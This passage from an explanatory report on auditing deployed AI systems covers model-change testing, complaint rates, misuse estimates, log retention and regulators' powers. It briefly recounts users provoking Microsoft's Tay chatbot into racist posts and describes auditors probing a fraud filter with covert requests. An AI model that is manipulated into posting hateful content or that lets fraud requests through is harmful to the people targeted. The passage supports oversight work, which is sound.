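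The developer can still plan the test. It could keep 3,000 emergency cases that doctors have already ranked, run both models on them, and have doctors examine every case where the models disagree. It would need a contract that gives it notice of the change and access to both models for some weeks. If the supplier switches off the old model before the new one has passed, the hospital has to take the chatbot out of service and have nurses sort the patients again.

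Neither set of rules would require any of this for a shop's chatbot, which is neither high-risk nor a medical device. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a modified version against. An audit of the shop's chatbot therefore expires only under the conditions its auditor wrote into the report, such as a change of model.

### Incidents, complaints and misuse

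Some problems appear only once people use a system. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, and within a day users had provoked it into posting racist messages. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Tay as an example of a use that emerges after deployment. A tester might have thought of provoking it the same way, but testers can't easily imitate thousands of users.

An incident, like a successful red-teaming attempt, shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, although a good investigation may also show why it happened. The number of complaints doesn't show how often failures happen either. If a chatbot gets 50 complaints in January and 100 in June, but has three times as many users by then, complaints per user have fallen by a third. To estimate the failure rate, auditors should also check a random sample of cases that nobody complained about.

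Misuse is hard to count because a provider sees only the attempts it detects. Suppose its filter blocked 900 attempts to get help with fraud last month. If the auditor secretly sends 40 fraudulent requests and the filter blocks 30, the filter catches about three-quarters of them, which suggests there were about 1,200 attempts in all. This estimate is accurate only if the real requests are as easy to detect as the auditor's. Determined fraudsters probably disguise theirs better, so the true number may be higher.

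Auditors need logs for most of this work, but the logs may be deleted too soon. The site with 200 labelled cases a month needs nine months of records to confirm a fall of three points, so it will never have enough if it deletes each log after the AI Act's minimum of six months. On the same schedule, a lender that waits a year for repayments would delete its scores before it could compare them with those repayments. The auditor should ask at the start for a longer retention period, or for a smaller record with only the score, the version and the eventual outcome. The smaller record is also easier to justify under privacy law.

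Privacy rules limit bias checks in particular. Companies that use sensitive data for these checks under the July 2026 amendment must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. They also must not give other parties access. An outside auditor may count as another party, and would then have to write the test for the company's own staff to run. A second auditor a year later may find the data deleted and have to collect them again.

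Schnurr notes that a company that sells access to a general-purpose system over the internet may have little idea how its customers use it, even if it has only a few. It might see a thousand requests from an employer to summarise CVs without knowing whether anyone was rejected because of the summaries. The employer knows whom it rejected but may not know which version of the model wrote each summary. An auditor investigating a complaint therefore needs records from both companies.

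Under the amendment, the EU's AI Office can order companies to give access to their AI systems, explain how they work and keep the data needed for an investigation. It can also appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI that is part of very large online platforms or search engines. An employer's auditor has no such powers and can see only the records that the employer's contract with its supplier provides for.
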